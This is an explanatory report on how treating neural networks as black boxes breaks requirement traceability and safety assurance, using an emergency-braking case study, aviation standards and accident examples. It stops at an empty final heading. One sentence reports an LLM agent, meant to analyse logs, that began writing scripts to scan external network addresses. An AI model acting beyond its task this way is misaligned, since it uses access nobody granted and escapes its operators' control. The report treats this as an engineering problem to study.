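# Treating a neural network as a black box in requirements engineering, and the problems this causes for safety assurance

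## What does it mean to treat a neural network as a black box?

Requirements engineering is the work of determining what a system and its parts must do, and how well. Engineers record this in statements called requirements, which they update as they build and change the system. In fields where a failure can kill, such as aviation, road vehicles and medical devices, some of these are safety requirements, meant to keep the risk of harm acceptably low. Engineers derive them from hazards, which are conditions of the system that can lead to an accident. Standards in these fields call for traceability, meaning recorded links between requirements, design, code, data and tests that an engineer can follow in either direction.

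Neural networks fit badly into this scheme because they learn their behaviour from examples, and what they learn is stored in millions of numbers that no one can yet read as a set of instructions. Many projects therefore describe the network only by its inputs and required outputs, and engineers call a part described this way a black box. The term covers two quite different situations, and telling them apart requires some background on how requirements become code and what a trained network contains.

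### One requirement, from hazard to test

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the whole chain of documents for SMIRK, an emergency-braking program that runs in a driving simulator and must stop a car for crossing pedestrians. In their hazard analysis, they found two ways the car could hurt someone. It might fail to detect a pedestrian, or it might brake hard for no reason ("ghost braking"), which the driver has no chance to counteract. They covered both hazards with one system safety requirement, that SMIRK must start emergency braking if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

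That requirement applies only inside the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which engineers intend the system to operate. SMIRK's ODD is limited to a rural asphalt road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

A high-level requirement then states what the software must achieve. When the radar reports an object less than four seconds from collision, SMIRK's recognition software must identify it if it is a pedestrian. The requirement has numerical targets, including 93% accuracy within 80 metres and a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres.

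Below that, conventional software has low-level requirements, from which a programmer can write source code with no further information. This definition comes from the aviation software standard DO-178C (cited in Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018, *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*). Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, describe the step to low-level requirements as one from "what is required" to "how to implement" it. They add that low-level requirements often include pseudo-code or formulae.

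For SMIRK's collision timing, a low-level requirement could be to divide the distance to the object by the speed at which the gap is closing, and notify the perception software if the result is below four seconds. A programmer turns that into a few lines of code. The trace is typically just a comment above the function with the requirement's identifier. A tester then feeds in an object 60 metres away with a closing speed of 20 metres per second and expects an alert, since the result is three seconds. Anyone who doubts the link can compare the requirement, the code and the test side by side.

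The camera half of the same requirement is handled differently. Once the radar has flagged an object, the software passes the latest image to a pedestrian detector, a neural network called YOLOv5s with 191 layers and about 7.5 million adjustable numbers. Borg and colleagues took it off the shelf and trained it without altering its design. Their documents contain no low-level requirement for recognising a person, and no code in SMIRK specifies how to do it. Instead, the documents link the high-level requirement to requirements on the images (which must, for example, show crossing pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres) and then to tests. The main set of tests runs the complete system through 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with an object such as a cone or a sphere.

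### Why traces run both ways

If an assessor starts from the requirements and finds one that leads to no code, the developers probably forgot it. Starting from the code can reveal code for which engineers cannot find a requirement. Such code may be superfluous or, as Aravantinos and Diehl point out, it may introduce functionality that nobody wanted, usually called an unintended function.

The failed maiden flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996 is an example of what can happen when code runs without a need. The rocket's inertial reference system, which measures its attitude and motion, contained an alignment function that served a purpose only before lift-off but stayed active afterwards. According to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the rocket lost all guidance and attitude information 37 seconds after main engine ignition, veered off its path and broke up. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*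 includes the general rule that no software function should run in flight unless it is needed. A link from code to requirement alone might not have caught the problem, because the function had a legitimate use on the launch pad. Someone also had to check whether there was still a reason to run it after lift-off.

Traces also don't help with a requirement that nobody wrote, even when every trace is in order. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then switched its classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

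Within those limits, keeping trace links seems to help. Patrick Mäder summarised a controlled experiment in *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017), a workshop volume edited by Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues. In the experiment, 71 people carried out real programming tasks, with trace links for half of the tasks. With links they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. They were working on ordinary software, where a link leads to something a person can read and change.

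### What a trained network consists of

A trained network has an architecture and a set of weights. The architecture is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds the products, and passes the results to the next layer. SMIRK's detector takes an image's pixel values as input and outputs boxes around supposed pedestrians, each with a confidence score.

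At the start of training, the weights are arbitrary and the boxes the network draws are useless. To train it, engineers need images that already have a correct box around each pedestrian. They also need a loss function, a formula that expresses the gap between the network's answer and the correct one as a single number, larger for a worse answer. The training program runs some images through the network, computes the loss, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats with more images. Borg and colleagues made ten passes through their training set. Engineers then test the network on images they have held back, and if the result isn't good enough, they change the architecture or the settings and train again. The finished product contains the architecture and the trained weights, which for SMIRK are a file of about 14 megabytes, but not the loss function.

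Engineers write the code that specifies a neural network's architecture, but nobody writes the values the network learns in training. Aravantinos and Diehl describe the outcome of training as memory values rather than code, since training leaves the code unchanged. Lennon and Ashmore (2017) conclude in *Progress Towards the Assurance of Non-Traditional Software* that the same generic network software could learn two very different functions. If SMIRK's detector were trained on pictures of traffic cones, it would become a cone detector without any change to the program. A reviewer could read every line of the code and learn how the network multiplies and adds, but still not know whether it will detect a child 40 metres ahead.

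Conventional software assurance makes the opposite assumption, that the structure of the code determines what the program does, so testers of ordinary software measure how much of the code their tests exercise. However, a single photograph exercises nearly all of the code in a typical image network.

### Encapsulation and opacity

Engineers routinely hide the internal workings of components on purpose. A car maker buys a brake controller with a specification of its inputs, outputs and timing, and designs the rest of the car around that interface. Large systems would be hard to build any other way. Safety work begins this way too. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly note in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* that analysts looking for system-level hazards treat the software as a black box, with little visibility into how it does its job.

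Such encapsulation is harmless as long as somebody can inspect the component's internals and vouch for them. The supplier of the brake controller, for example, has the source code, the low-level requirements and the test records. *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins and Kelly, 2012) sets out what information a supplier on a defence project has to provide so that the buyer can complete the safety argument for the whole platform.

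Ariane 5 again shows what can go wrong when engineers treat a component as a black box. The inertial unit had flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches, Furniss reported for FlightGlobal, but nobody had tested how it would perform in the new rocket's different launch profile. The unit's workings were fully readable, so specialists could have examined them for the new flight, as they did after the accident.

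A neural network can be opaque even when nothing about it is hidden. Anyone can download the weights of SMIRK's detector, but reading them does not explain the detector's decisions. Markus Borg, Cristofer Englund and Boris Durán, in their contribution to the 2017 volume by Antoniol and colleagues, called a typical deep learning model opaque because engineers can neither review it like code nor test it exhaustively. Such a model spreads information over what may be hundreds of millions of parameters, and they judged that a human could not, at that time, interpret how and where it makes decisions. A supplier that trained the network can vouch for the data, the settings and the measured results, but is in much the same position as the customer when it comes to identifying which weights make the car stop for a pedestrian.

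The two cases look identical on a system diagram, a rectangle with arrows going in and out, so using one term for both can mislead. A team that specifies its network purely by its interface appears to be following normal good practice, and up to a point it is. The difference becomes apparent when an assessor asks to see inside the network and finds only 14 megabytes of numbers.

### What an assessor needs to know

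Safety assurance means establishing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe in its intended use. It often ends in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated context. The argument divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each rests on something concrete, such as a test report or the record of a review. Hawkins and Kelly argue in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence* that the only way to decide whether evidence is sufficient is to ask how well it supports an explicit claim in the argument. Safety cases grow quickly. The one for SMIRK's ML component (the trained models and the processing of their inputs and outputs) draws on 34 separate items, although it covers only one pedestrian on an otherwise empty country road.

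Hawkins and colleagues compared the main software safety standards and found the same few ideas in them, expressed in different terms. They call these ideas the "4+1" principles, counting the last separately because it governs how thoroughly engineers must establish the other four.

| Principle | Content | Does it need a view of the inside? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety requirements address the software's contribution to system hazards | No |
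| 2 | The requirements keep their intent as engineers break them down | Yes |
| 3 | The software satisfies the requirements | In part: tests can run from outside, code review cannot |
| 4 | Engineers identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software | Largely |
| 4+1 | Confidence matches the software's contribution to risk | Not to set the level, but often to reach it |

Principle 1 can be applied without looking inside the software. Some infusion pumps have misread one keystroke as several, so when a nurse entered 10 millilitres per hour, the pump registered 100. Anyone who understands pumps and patients can write a requirement to prevent this error without seeing any code.

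The crash of Lufthansa Flight 2904 at Warsaw in 1993, which killed two of the 70 people on board, illustrates the problem with principle 2. A sound high-level requirement prohibited deploying the spoilers and thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft, in the air. In simplified form, the detailed requirements defined "on the ground" as more than 12 tons of weight on each main landing gear or, for the spoilers only, wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The aircraft touched down banked to one side on a very wet runway, with weight on one gear and a wheel that skimmed over the water instead of spinning. Neither condition was met, so the software kept the spoilers and reversers off, exactly as specified. An engineer who reads those two conditions can at least ask what happens if the aircraft lands on one gear and its wheel skims over water. A pedestrian detector also has some internal working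 notion of what counts as a person, but it is not written down for an engineer to question.

Principle 4 concerns behaviour that arises from the design. In 2005, a flight-data unit on a Boeing 777 flying from Perth began using an accelerometer that had failed about four years earlier, because after a restart the unit's software no longer treated the device as faulty. Foreseeing this requires knowing how the unit stores its record of faults.

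Banks and Ashmore apply the principles to machine learning and conclude that current practice can arguably satisfy only principles 1 and 4+1 adequately. Developers cannot specify a model's exact behaviour in low-level requirements, assure it through verification, or predict it well enough to find the hazards. Their conclusion about 4+1 seems generous. Engineers decide how much confidence a part needs by looking at the system around it. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, for instance, an independent hard-wired protection system reduces the confidence needed in the computerised one. But the Boeing 777's primary flight computers have no such backup, so engineers gained the necessary confidence partly through mathematical proofs about the design, which require a design that people can read.

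### Where should the trace end?

Borg, Englund and Durán raised the problem with traceability researchers in 2017. They asked whether a manufacturer that traces the requirement "stop for crossing pedestrians" to a deep learning component must then link it to specific parts of the network, or may link it to the training examples, such as a million images of crossing pedestrians.

They saw three places where a trace might end. One is a "safety cage" around the network, a set of separate checks that catch doubtful inputs or outputs. SMIRK's safety cage includes hand-written rules, such as the rule that pedestrians do not fly, and a trace can end there as usual. But the cage also includes a part that rejects images unlike the training data, and this part is itself a trained network, so tracing a requirement to it raises the same problem again. A trace could also end in a model of the network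 that humans can interpret, if someone can build one that represents the network accurately.

The remaining candidate for the low-level requirements is the training data. Banks and Ashmore come close to this view by treating the data as an abstract form of those requirements, since it does much to determine the network's behaviour. An advantage of using the data is that people can inspect the images, count them and check their labels. But a low-level requirement for the collision timer covers every distance and speed the radar can report, whereas even a million photographs record only particular moments and will not include every pedestrian the car meets.

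## Why do development teams treat the network as opaque?

Safety engineers were concerned about the opacity of neural networks long before deep learning. In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, published in the early 2000s, Kurd and Kelly wrote that one of the key problems in arguing that a network is safe is the lack of a "white-box view", which would let an analyst follow how the network arrives at its output. They explained that a typical network's function is spread across its weights in a way nobody can follow, so engineers have to judge the network by its overall error on test examples. Medicine, industrial control and defence already used networks, but only to advise people, because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for giving them a greater role.

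Kurd and Kelly proposed four safety criteria for neural networks. The network must have learned the intended function, or at least a safe part of it. Its behaviour must stay predictable and repeatable while it learns, it must tolerate faulty inputs, and it must not produce hazardous outputs. To check the first criterion, they wanted methods that examine the neurons and weights, because they thought studying outputs for given inputs would not be enough.

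Neural networks have since moved from advising people to braking cars, but many teams still specify only their external behaviour. The literature gives several reasons, some more convincing than others.

### Functions nobody can write down

A neural network is most useful for tasks that engineers cannot explain how to do. *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2022), a review of 43 studies, gives the example of defining a pedestrian for a self-driving car, which every person might do differently. An engineer could start with a head, two legs and an upright posture, but would then need rules for wheelchair users, people bent over pushchairs and children half hidden by parked vans. *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* (Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues, 2024), a review of 126 studies, also lists the pedestrian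 detector among the components for which engineers struggle to write unambiguous requirements.

Rahimi and colleagues, whose work is among the 43 studies, used web searches and a set of street images to collect the features that describe a pedestrian, and built a model from them. A team could use such a model to decide what its training images should show, but it does not provide a procedure for turning pixels into a box around a person.

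Teams also find it hard to predict what a network will be able to do. For *Requirements Elicitation and Modelling of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues worked with three members of a team that had built a phone app to remind people with type 2 diabetes to get up and move. The team had wanted the model to set goals, but it could not, so users had to enter the settings by hand. A detailed requirement for goal setting written at the start would have described a function the model never performed.

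This reason is convincing for perception, but some teams use AI without asking whether they need it. *Requirements Practices and Gaps When Engineering Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ahmad, Abdelrazek et al., 2023) reports a survey of 29 practitioners in which only 12 selected the feasibility of an AI solution as a matter for requirements work. The difficulty of writing a function down also doesn't explain why the finished network is opaque. If a team trained a network to do the division in SMIRK's collision timer, the team would have a complete low-level requirement but still couldn't point to the division in the weights.

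### Weights without a readable meaning

To change what ordinary software decides, a developer has to understand the code well enough to edit it, whereas a data scientist usually changes the training data and retrains the network. Vogelsang and Borg (2019) draw this contrast in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, an early study based on interviews with four data scientists, two in research and two in industry. A team can therefore complete a project without needing to read the network's weights. The weights are also hard to interpret, because no single weight has a meaning on its own.

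This reason has the firmest basis, but it applies to neural networks, not to every kind of machine learning, and using a network is a choice. One of the four interviewees, who builds credit-risk models for a finance company, often restricts the models so that people can see how the inputs relate to the output. The restricted models lose some predictive power, but customers usually prefer them. Another interviewee drops input features whenever a smaller set performs about as well.

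Part of the opacity is a choice, at least in finance. A loan officer can interpret the inputs to a credit model, such as income and existing debt. It is harder to see how a team would have that choice with camera images, because a single pixel means nothing on its own.

### Who sets the targets

Requirements engineers often play little part in machine learning projects. *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 188 practitioners from 25 countries. Asked who deals with requirements in their organisation, 56% named project leaders, 55% data scientists and only 11% requirements engineers (respondents could name several). The most common place to record requirements was a notebook, an interactive document in which data scientists process data and train models. Almost 17% said their projects did not document requirements.

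When data scientists set the targets, they tend to choose scores. One of Vogelsang and Borg's interviewees regarded predictive power as a functional requirement and said that customers do not understand the measures. Another explained how a score can mislead. If 10% of the records in a database contain errors, a program that always answers "no error" is 90% accurate but finds none of the errors.

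*Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2022) draws on 163 papers to list the concerns of each role on a machine learning project. Requirements engineers handle system scope, while data scientists handle model performance and explainability. If a car project divides the work this way, one person knows where the car will drive and another decides which score is good enough.

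Information can get lost between the teams that train a model and the teams that build the product around it. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2021) reports interviews with 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, 13 of which built the model first and designed a product around it later. The teams that trained the models seldom received requirements beyond accuracy and data security. One participant's team did not know the model's intended domain and so could not decide which data was in scope. In a car project, this would mean training a pedestrian detector without an operational design domain (ODD). *On the Interaction between Software Engineers and Data Scientists* (2024) cites another interview study, in which most mismatches between data scientists, software engineers and operations staff came from incorrect assumptions about the model.

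The roles are less separate in open-source projects. *The Product Beyond the Model* (2023) examined 30 open-source products that use machine learning and identified the backgrounds of 92 core contributors. Of these, 74 were mainly software engineers and ten were machine learning specialists, and people of both backgrounds commonly worked on both kinds of code. The study covered only public activity, and small open-source teams are a poor guide to how a car maker works. The division of labour helps to explain why a team writes down only a score, but closing the gap between the roles would not make the network more transparent, because a software engineer who trains the network can't interpret its weights either.

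### Models from somewhere else

Many teams do not train their models from scratch. Sens, Knopp and colleagues (2024) analysed 2,928 open-source systems in *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems* and found that reuse of pre-trained models is common. SMIRK's off-the-shelf detector is a typical example of reusing a design that others developed.

How much a buyer can see of a model depends on how it is delivered. A buyer who downloads a model has the weights but may know little about the training data, while one who uses it through an interface may have neither the weights nor any knowledge of the data. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* describes a company that hired an outside firm with four data scientists to build a model for quality control in its production process. The company gave the firm its own confidential data and received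 an interface to which its software could send inputs and get back predictions. It therefore knew the training data well, but its software used the model only through that interface.

*Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 36 practitioners who build agents, programs in which a large language model uses software tools to carry out tasks. One practitioner called an agent a "black box" and traditional software a "white box". The practitioners often specify a capability, such as a certain speed or the ability to run locally, but not which model will provide it. Teams then build the agent, watch what it does and revise the requirements. In one project, an agent meant to analyse logs began writing scripts to scan external network addresses, and a practitioner proposed a complete rewrite of its instructions. The team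 discovered this unintended function from the agent's behaviour, since the decision was not written in code that anyone could have reviewed.

Even the supplier of a model cannot interpret its weights, but a team that buys the model may also lack access to the training data. A team that rents a model may be able to trace a requirement only to a test result.

### Time and demand

The evidence is mixed on how much demand there is for explainability, meaning that people can understand why a model gives the answers it does, so a lack of demand may not fully explain why teams treat the network as opaque. The practitioners in *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* reported no requirements for explainability, although the paper, somewhat inconsistently, also lists it among the constraints that teams with an existing product often pass on. In the survey by Alves and colleagues,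 38% counted explainability among the critical qualities of their projects, well behind data quality (70%) but ahead of usability. Vogelsang and Borg's finance customers were willing to give up accuracy for explainability.

There is some demand for explainability, but not necessarily for the kind a safety assessor needs. In their 2023 survey, Ahmad and colleagues gave participants a list of needs related to explainability and trust. Of the 29 participants, 19 chose explaining to users how the system uses their information, and ten chose explaining the system's limitations. A project can do the first without examining the network. Neither would tell an assessor which part of a detector fulfils the requirement to stop for pedestrians.

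The evidence that time pressure is a cause is weaker still. Three participants in *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* reported deploying inferior models because they had run out of time. Such a team would probably not spend weeks studying a network's weights, but this is only a plausible guess, and none of these studies measured how long such an analysis would take.

### How common is the practice?

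Nobody appears to have measured how many projects treat their networks as black boxes. Belani, Vuković and Car (2019), in *Requirements Engineering Challenges in Building AI-Based Complex Systems*, warned that adding a machine learning subsystem as a "black-box" element seems to violate traceability, but they argued from the literature and did not count projects. Alves and colleagues asked a different question, who handles requirements and how, and recruited respondents through partner companies and social media.

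Ahmad and colleagues provide slightly more relevant evidence, because they asked survey participants which kinds of requirement they write. Of the 29 participants, 21 specified functional requirements for the AI part, 15 specified data requirements and three specified nothing. The answers do not show how detailed those requirements were. Only three participants had worked in requirements roles, and none had worked on automated vehicles, although the same researchers had found that autonomous systems were the most common field in the literature.

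The two mapping studies count papers, so a problem that many researchers mention ranks high regardless of how many projects have it. Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues sorted 27 challenges into nine groups and found the most in requirements specification. In the smaller review by Ahmad and colleagues, 13 of the 43 studies had no empirical part. The sources also overlap, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it appears. Both reviews include the same interviews with four data scientists, and most of the challenges listed as answer options in the 2023 survey came from the researchers' own earlier review.

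Public code does not answer this question either. *The Product Beyond the Model* looked for material showing how data scientists gather and document requirements, and found none it could use.

It is still fair to say that many projects treat the network as opaque, since practitioners in different countries and kinds of company described much the same habits from 2019 to 2026. Saying that most projects do would be a guess. Safety-critical projects barely feature in the interviews and surveys, so even the rough proportion of them that do this is unknown.

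### The case for specifying behaviour

Defenders of the practice can reasonably argue that safety depends on the system's behaviour, since a car that does not brake can injure a pedestrian whatever its network's weights are. Engineers also specify brake controllers and radar units at their interfaces, and Sens and colleagues note that developers typically wrap a model in its own software module, with code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. Even Kurd and Kelly framed most of their criteria in terms of observable behaviour, and suggested monitors or fixed bounds on the output to prevent hazardous outputs.

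Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, show how far a team can get this way. They start from a standard formula in requirements engineering:

D, S ⊨ R

Here D stands for assumptions about the environment, S for the specification of what the machine does, and R for the requirement. The formula means that if the assumptions hold and the machine behaves as specified, it meets the requirement. With a learned component, S is often incomplete, so development teams look for environments in which the machine doesn't meet the requirement.

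Bennaceur and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector connected to a conventional braking controller in a driving simulator. A program searches for failures by generating scenarios that vary the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction of crossing. A failure counts against the system only if it occurs in conditions for which engineers intend the system. The search found that the car sometimes did not brake properly for small children, for people crossing from left to right, or in bad weather. The team can then retrain the detector, revise the requirement or narrow the stated conditions, for instance to exclude extreme fog. The search revealed the trouble with children without anyone reading the network's weights, and a person who read all of them might never have noticed it. Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim to find every failure, since the search covers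 only the factors that someone has put into it.

The comparison with a brake controller is weaker than it sounds because it assumes a clean boundary around the network. In 12 of the 30 products in *The Product Beyond the Model*, developers often had to change the machine learning code and the rest of the code together. In one of them, the script for a speech recognition model directly updated a button on the screen, so changing the button meant changing the script. The 30 products were desktop, web and phone applications, and a car maker would probably keep the two kinds of code more separate. But Sens and colleagues mention perception systems for autonomous driving with up to 28 interacting models, where much of the data crossing an interface is one network's estimate being passed to another.

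The specification for a brake controller can also state the correct output for every input, whereas one for a pedestrian detector usually sets a target averaged over many images. If the permitted miss rate is 7%, a detector can meet that specification even when most of the pedestrians it misses are children, unless there is a separate limit for children.

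## Which links between requirement and implementation are lost?

When a team specifies a network only by its behaviour, much of the usual chain from requirement to code remains, but it breaks between the high-level requirement and the source code. For each item that DO-178C expects a software project to deliver, Aravantinos and Diehl looked for the part of a deep learning project that plays the same role. The table follows their comparison, except for the conversion step and the last row, which come from *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace.

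| Item | With hand-written code | With a trained network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| System requirement | Sets what the whole system must do | The same | Survives |
| High-level requirement | Sets what the software must achieve | The same, often with a target score | Survives |
| Software architecture and low-level requirements | Divide the function into parts and define how each works | Stop at the edge of the network | Disappear |
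| Source code | Programmers write it from the low-level requirements | Splits into hand-written layer code and trained weights | Changes |
| Object code (what the computer runs) | A compiler produces it from the source code | The same, after a conversion of the trained model | Survives |
| High-level tests | Must all pass | Held-back examples, some of which the network gets wrong | Change |
| Low-level tests | Check each low-level requirement | Have nothing to check against | Disappear |
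| Structural coverage | Shows which code the tests have not reached | One test reaches nearly everything | Loses its use |

In ordinary software, the architecture divides a function into components, and each component gets its own requirements. A neural network also has an architecture, but no engineer has written a requirement for layer 40 of SMIRK's detector. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that this is unavoidable for most functions that people use networks for, because if engineers could divide such a function into smaller ones with precise requirements, they could program those by hand.

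Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an exception, a Collins Aerospace function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It uses a compact network to replace an algorithm that needs a lot of computing. Engineers could write low-level requirements for this calculation, but they could not link them to particular weights.

Nobody has read the weights of a trained network, and Aravantinos and Diehl point out that inspection does not help. Programmers do not read everything a compiler produces either, but a compiler translates each line by fixed rules, and an engineer can inspect the result.

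The link from requirement to test remains, but it shows only how SMIRK's detector performs on average. If ordinary software fails a test, someone normally has to fix it, but the detector can miss a few pedestrians and still pass.

The aviation industry reached a similar diagnosis. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI) ran a project whose members included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the US regulator, the FAA. AVSI's *Final Report AFE 87* (2020) concludes that engineers can extract a network's weights and connections, but that these do not describe the intended behaviour, so engineers may be unable to trace from the network back to its requirements. A year later, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE published a joint "Statement of Concerns" (SAE AIR6988, EUROCAE ER-022), which SAE titled *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). In it, the committee checked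 whether existing aerospace standards are compatible with machine learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee found that models defined by data challenge the usual ways of capturing requirements, tracing them and representing a design.

A neural network whose weights are fixed after training repeats the same arithmetic every time, and Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its outputs as "neither random nor unpredictable". *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) is therefore wrong about such networks when it argues that they break traceability by not always giving the same output for the same input. Traceability is a problem even when the output is repeatable, because a tester can repeat a test on SMIRK's detector many times and still not know which weights produced the result.

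### What the missing links were for

According to AVSI, aviation assurance supports the claims that software meets its requirements and that it does nothing else. Tests against requirements support the first claim, while the second depends on a design that people can read. Both matter because aviation safety assessments assume that a sufficiently strict development process keeps design errors out, rather than assigning software a probability of failure.

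That assumption also affects redundancy. An aircraft maker can run the same program on several independent computers so that one hardware fault does not disable the function, but an error in the program will be in every copy. AVSI therefore warns that this kind of redundancy may need to change for learned components.

An engineer can look for unintended functions in ordinary code by checking what each piece is for. With a neural network, the engineer first has to think of a situation where it might misbehave. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) gives an example from a Boeing collision-avoidance network, which Cofer and two colleagues analysed with Marabou, a program that checks whether a stated property holds over a whole range of inputs. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another one flying dangerously close in the same direction, but found that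 it does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. This check is strong, but it covers only the properties that engineers have written down.

Forgotten requirements are harder to notice with a neural network because every requirement traces to the same file of weights. No requirement stands out as lacking an implementation, so the list of links looks complete whatever the network has learned. If a team required its detector to recognise wheelchair users but trained it without pictures of them, that requirement would still trace to the weights.

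Finding the cause of a failure also becomes harder. After the Warsaw crash, investigators could identify the two conditions that had kept the spoilers shut, and engineers could change them. When a neural network fails, the fault may lie in the data, the model's structure, the weights, the training settings or the underlying software library, according to *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues, 2020), a report on a workshop sponsored by the US National Science Foundation. The report describes developers changing whatever they believe will help and training again, usually without identifying the root cause. Editing the weights directly is not a good alternative, because developers cannot interpret how the changes affect behaviour.

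### What changes after retraining

Engineers also use trace links to work out what a change affects, which they call impact analysis. Suppose they lower the wheel-speed threshold in the Warsaw software from 72 knots. They can follow the links to the requirement behind that number, the code that uses it and the tests they need to repeat. They can keep the test results for unrelated functions if they can show that the change does not affect those functions.

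When a team retrains a neural network to change one behaviour, any other behaviour may change too. For example, a team might add pictures of children to SMIRK's training set to change how the detector treats children. Training can adjust any of the detector's 7.5 million parameters, and the detector uses the same parameters for adults, cones and empty roads. The old test results therefore may not hold for the retrained network.

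Running all the tests again and comparing the scores is necessary, but an average can hide new failures. Suppose the old detector misses the pedestrian in 70 of 1,000 test scenes and the new one misses 50. The new detector may have fixed 20 misses and introduced none, or it may have fixed all 70 and missed 50 pedestrians whom the old one detected. Its miss rate is the same in both cases.

A negative flip is a case that a model gets right before an update and wrong after it. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) describes two updates that have the same effect on overall accuracy, although one causes negative flips in one case out of ten and the other in three out of ten. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that in image classifiers, a slight shift in the boundary between two classes can cause a negative flip even when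 the old model was confident.

The best numbers here come from a study of language models, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026), which compared old and new versions of several openly available models. On one set of programming problems, the old version in each of five updates had solved between 43 and 125 usable problems, and the new version failed on 10 to 17 of these. Sheng and Lu then looked for warning signs, such as low confidence in the new model or a large difference between the two versions' probabilities. Some signs helped on some tasks, but none was best across all tasks and updates.

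These updates replaced one released model with another, a bigger change than adding some images to a training set, so the rates are weak evidence about a pedestrian detector. The difficulty of predicting flips is more relevant. A team can find every flip on its test set by comparing two detectors image by image, but it has no reliable way to tell where else the new detector has become worse. AVSI recommends recertifying a system before any change made in service goes into use.

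### Why structural coverage stops working

Testers of ordinary software write tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, the share of the code that those tests exercise. If some code is not exercised, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose. Coverage is therefore a second way to find unintended functions.

A strict form, called modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. According to *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (2025), the usual version needs at least one more test than there are conditions. The simplified Warsaw rule for spoilers has three conditions: enough weight on the left gear, enough weight on the right gear, or wheels turning fast enough. It needs at least four tests:

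| Left gear loaded | Right gear loaded | Wheels fast | Spoilers allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two middle rows describe a landing like the one at Warsaw, with weight on only one gear and wheels that are not spinning. Any set of tests that meets the criterion must include both rows. The software would have passed these tests, since it behaved as specified. But a tester would have had to write down that an aircraft with one gear on the runway must not use its spoilers, and might have questioned that rule.

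A very small network shows what happens to this method. Suppose a team trains one to replace SMIRK's collision timer, which should give an alert when an object is less than four seconds away. The inputs are the distance *d* in metres and the closing speed *v* in metres per second. The network has two neurons, the units that make up a layer. Each adds a constant to its weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero:

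A = max(0, 4*v* − *d*)

B = max(0, 10 − *v*)

output = A − 3B

A separate line of ordinary code gives an alert if the output is above zero. Here are two tests:

| Distance and speed | Time to collision | A | B | Output | Alert | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m, 20 m/s | 3 s | 20 | 0 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| 10 m, 5 m/s | 2 s | 10 | 5 | −5 | No | No |

The first test passes, and it runs all of the network's code because both neurons use the same few instructions with different numbers. It also covers both branches of the step that replaces negative results with zero, because 4*v* − *d* is positive and 10 − *v* is negative. Coverage is complete after one test, yet the network has a dangerous fault. Below 10 metres per second, neuron B reduces the output, so the alert comes late or not at all.

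A programmer who wanted the same behaviour would have to write something like this:

```
if v < 10:
    alert = d < 7*v - 30
else:
    alert = d < 4*v
```

After the first test, a coverage tool would show that the line for low speeds had never run. The tester would then find that no requirement specified special treatment below 10 metres per second. In the network, the same unintended function is in the weights, which coverage tools do not measure.

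*Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) describes researchers' proposals to measure the activity of neurons instead of the execution of code. This would work well in the example, because neuron B gives zero in the first test, which would prompt a tester to look at its weights and try a lower speed. In a real image network, however, a tester usually cannot tell what an inactive neuron responds to or which requirement should cover it. Devanbu and colleagues thought neuron coverage a plausible measure of progress in testing, but noted that researchers had not yet established how it relates to the quality of a model.

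### A gap in the safety case

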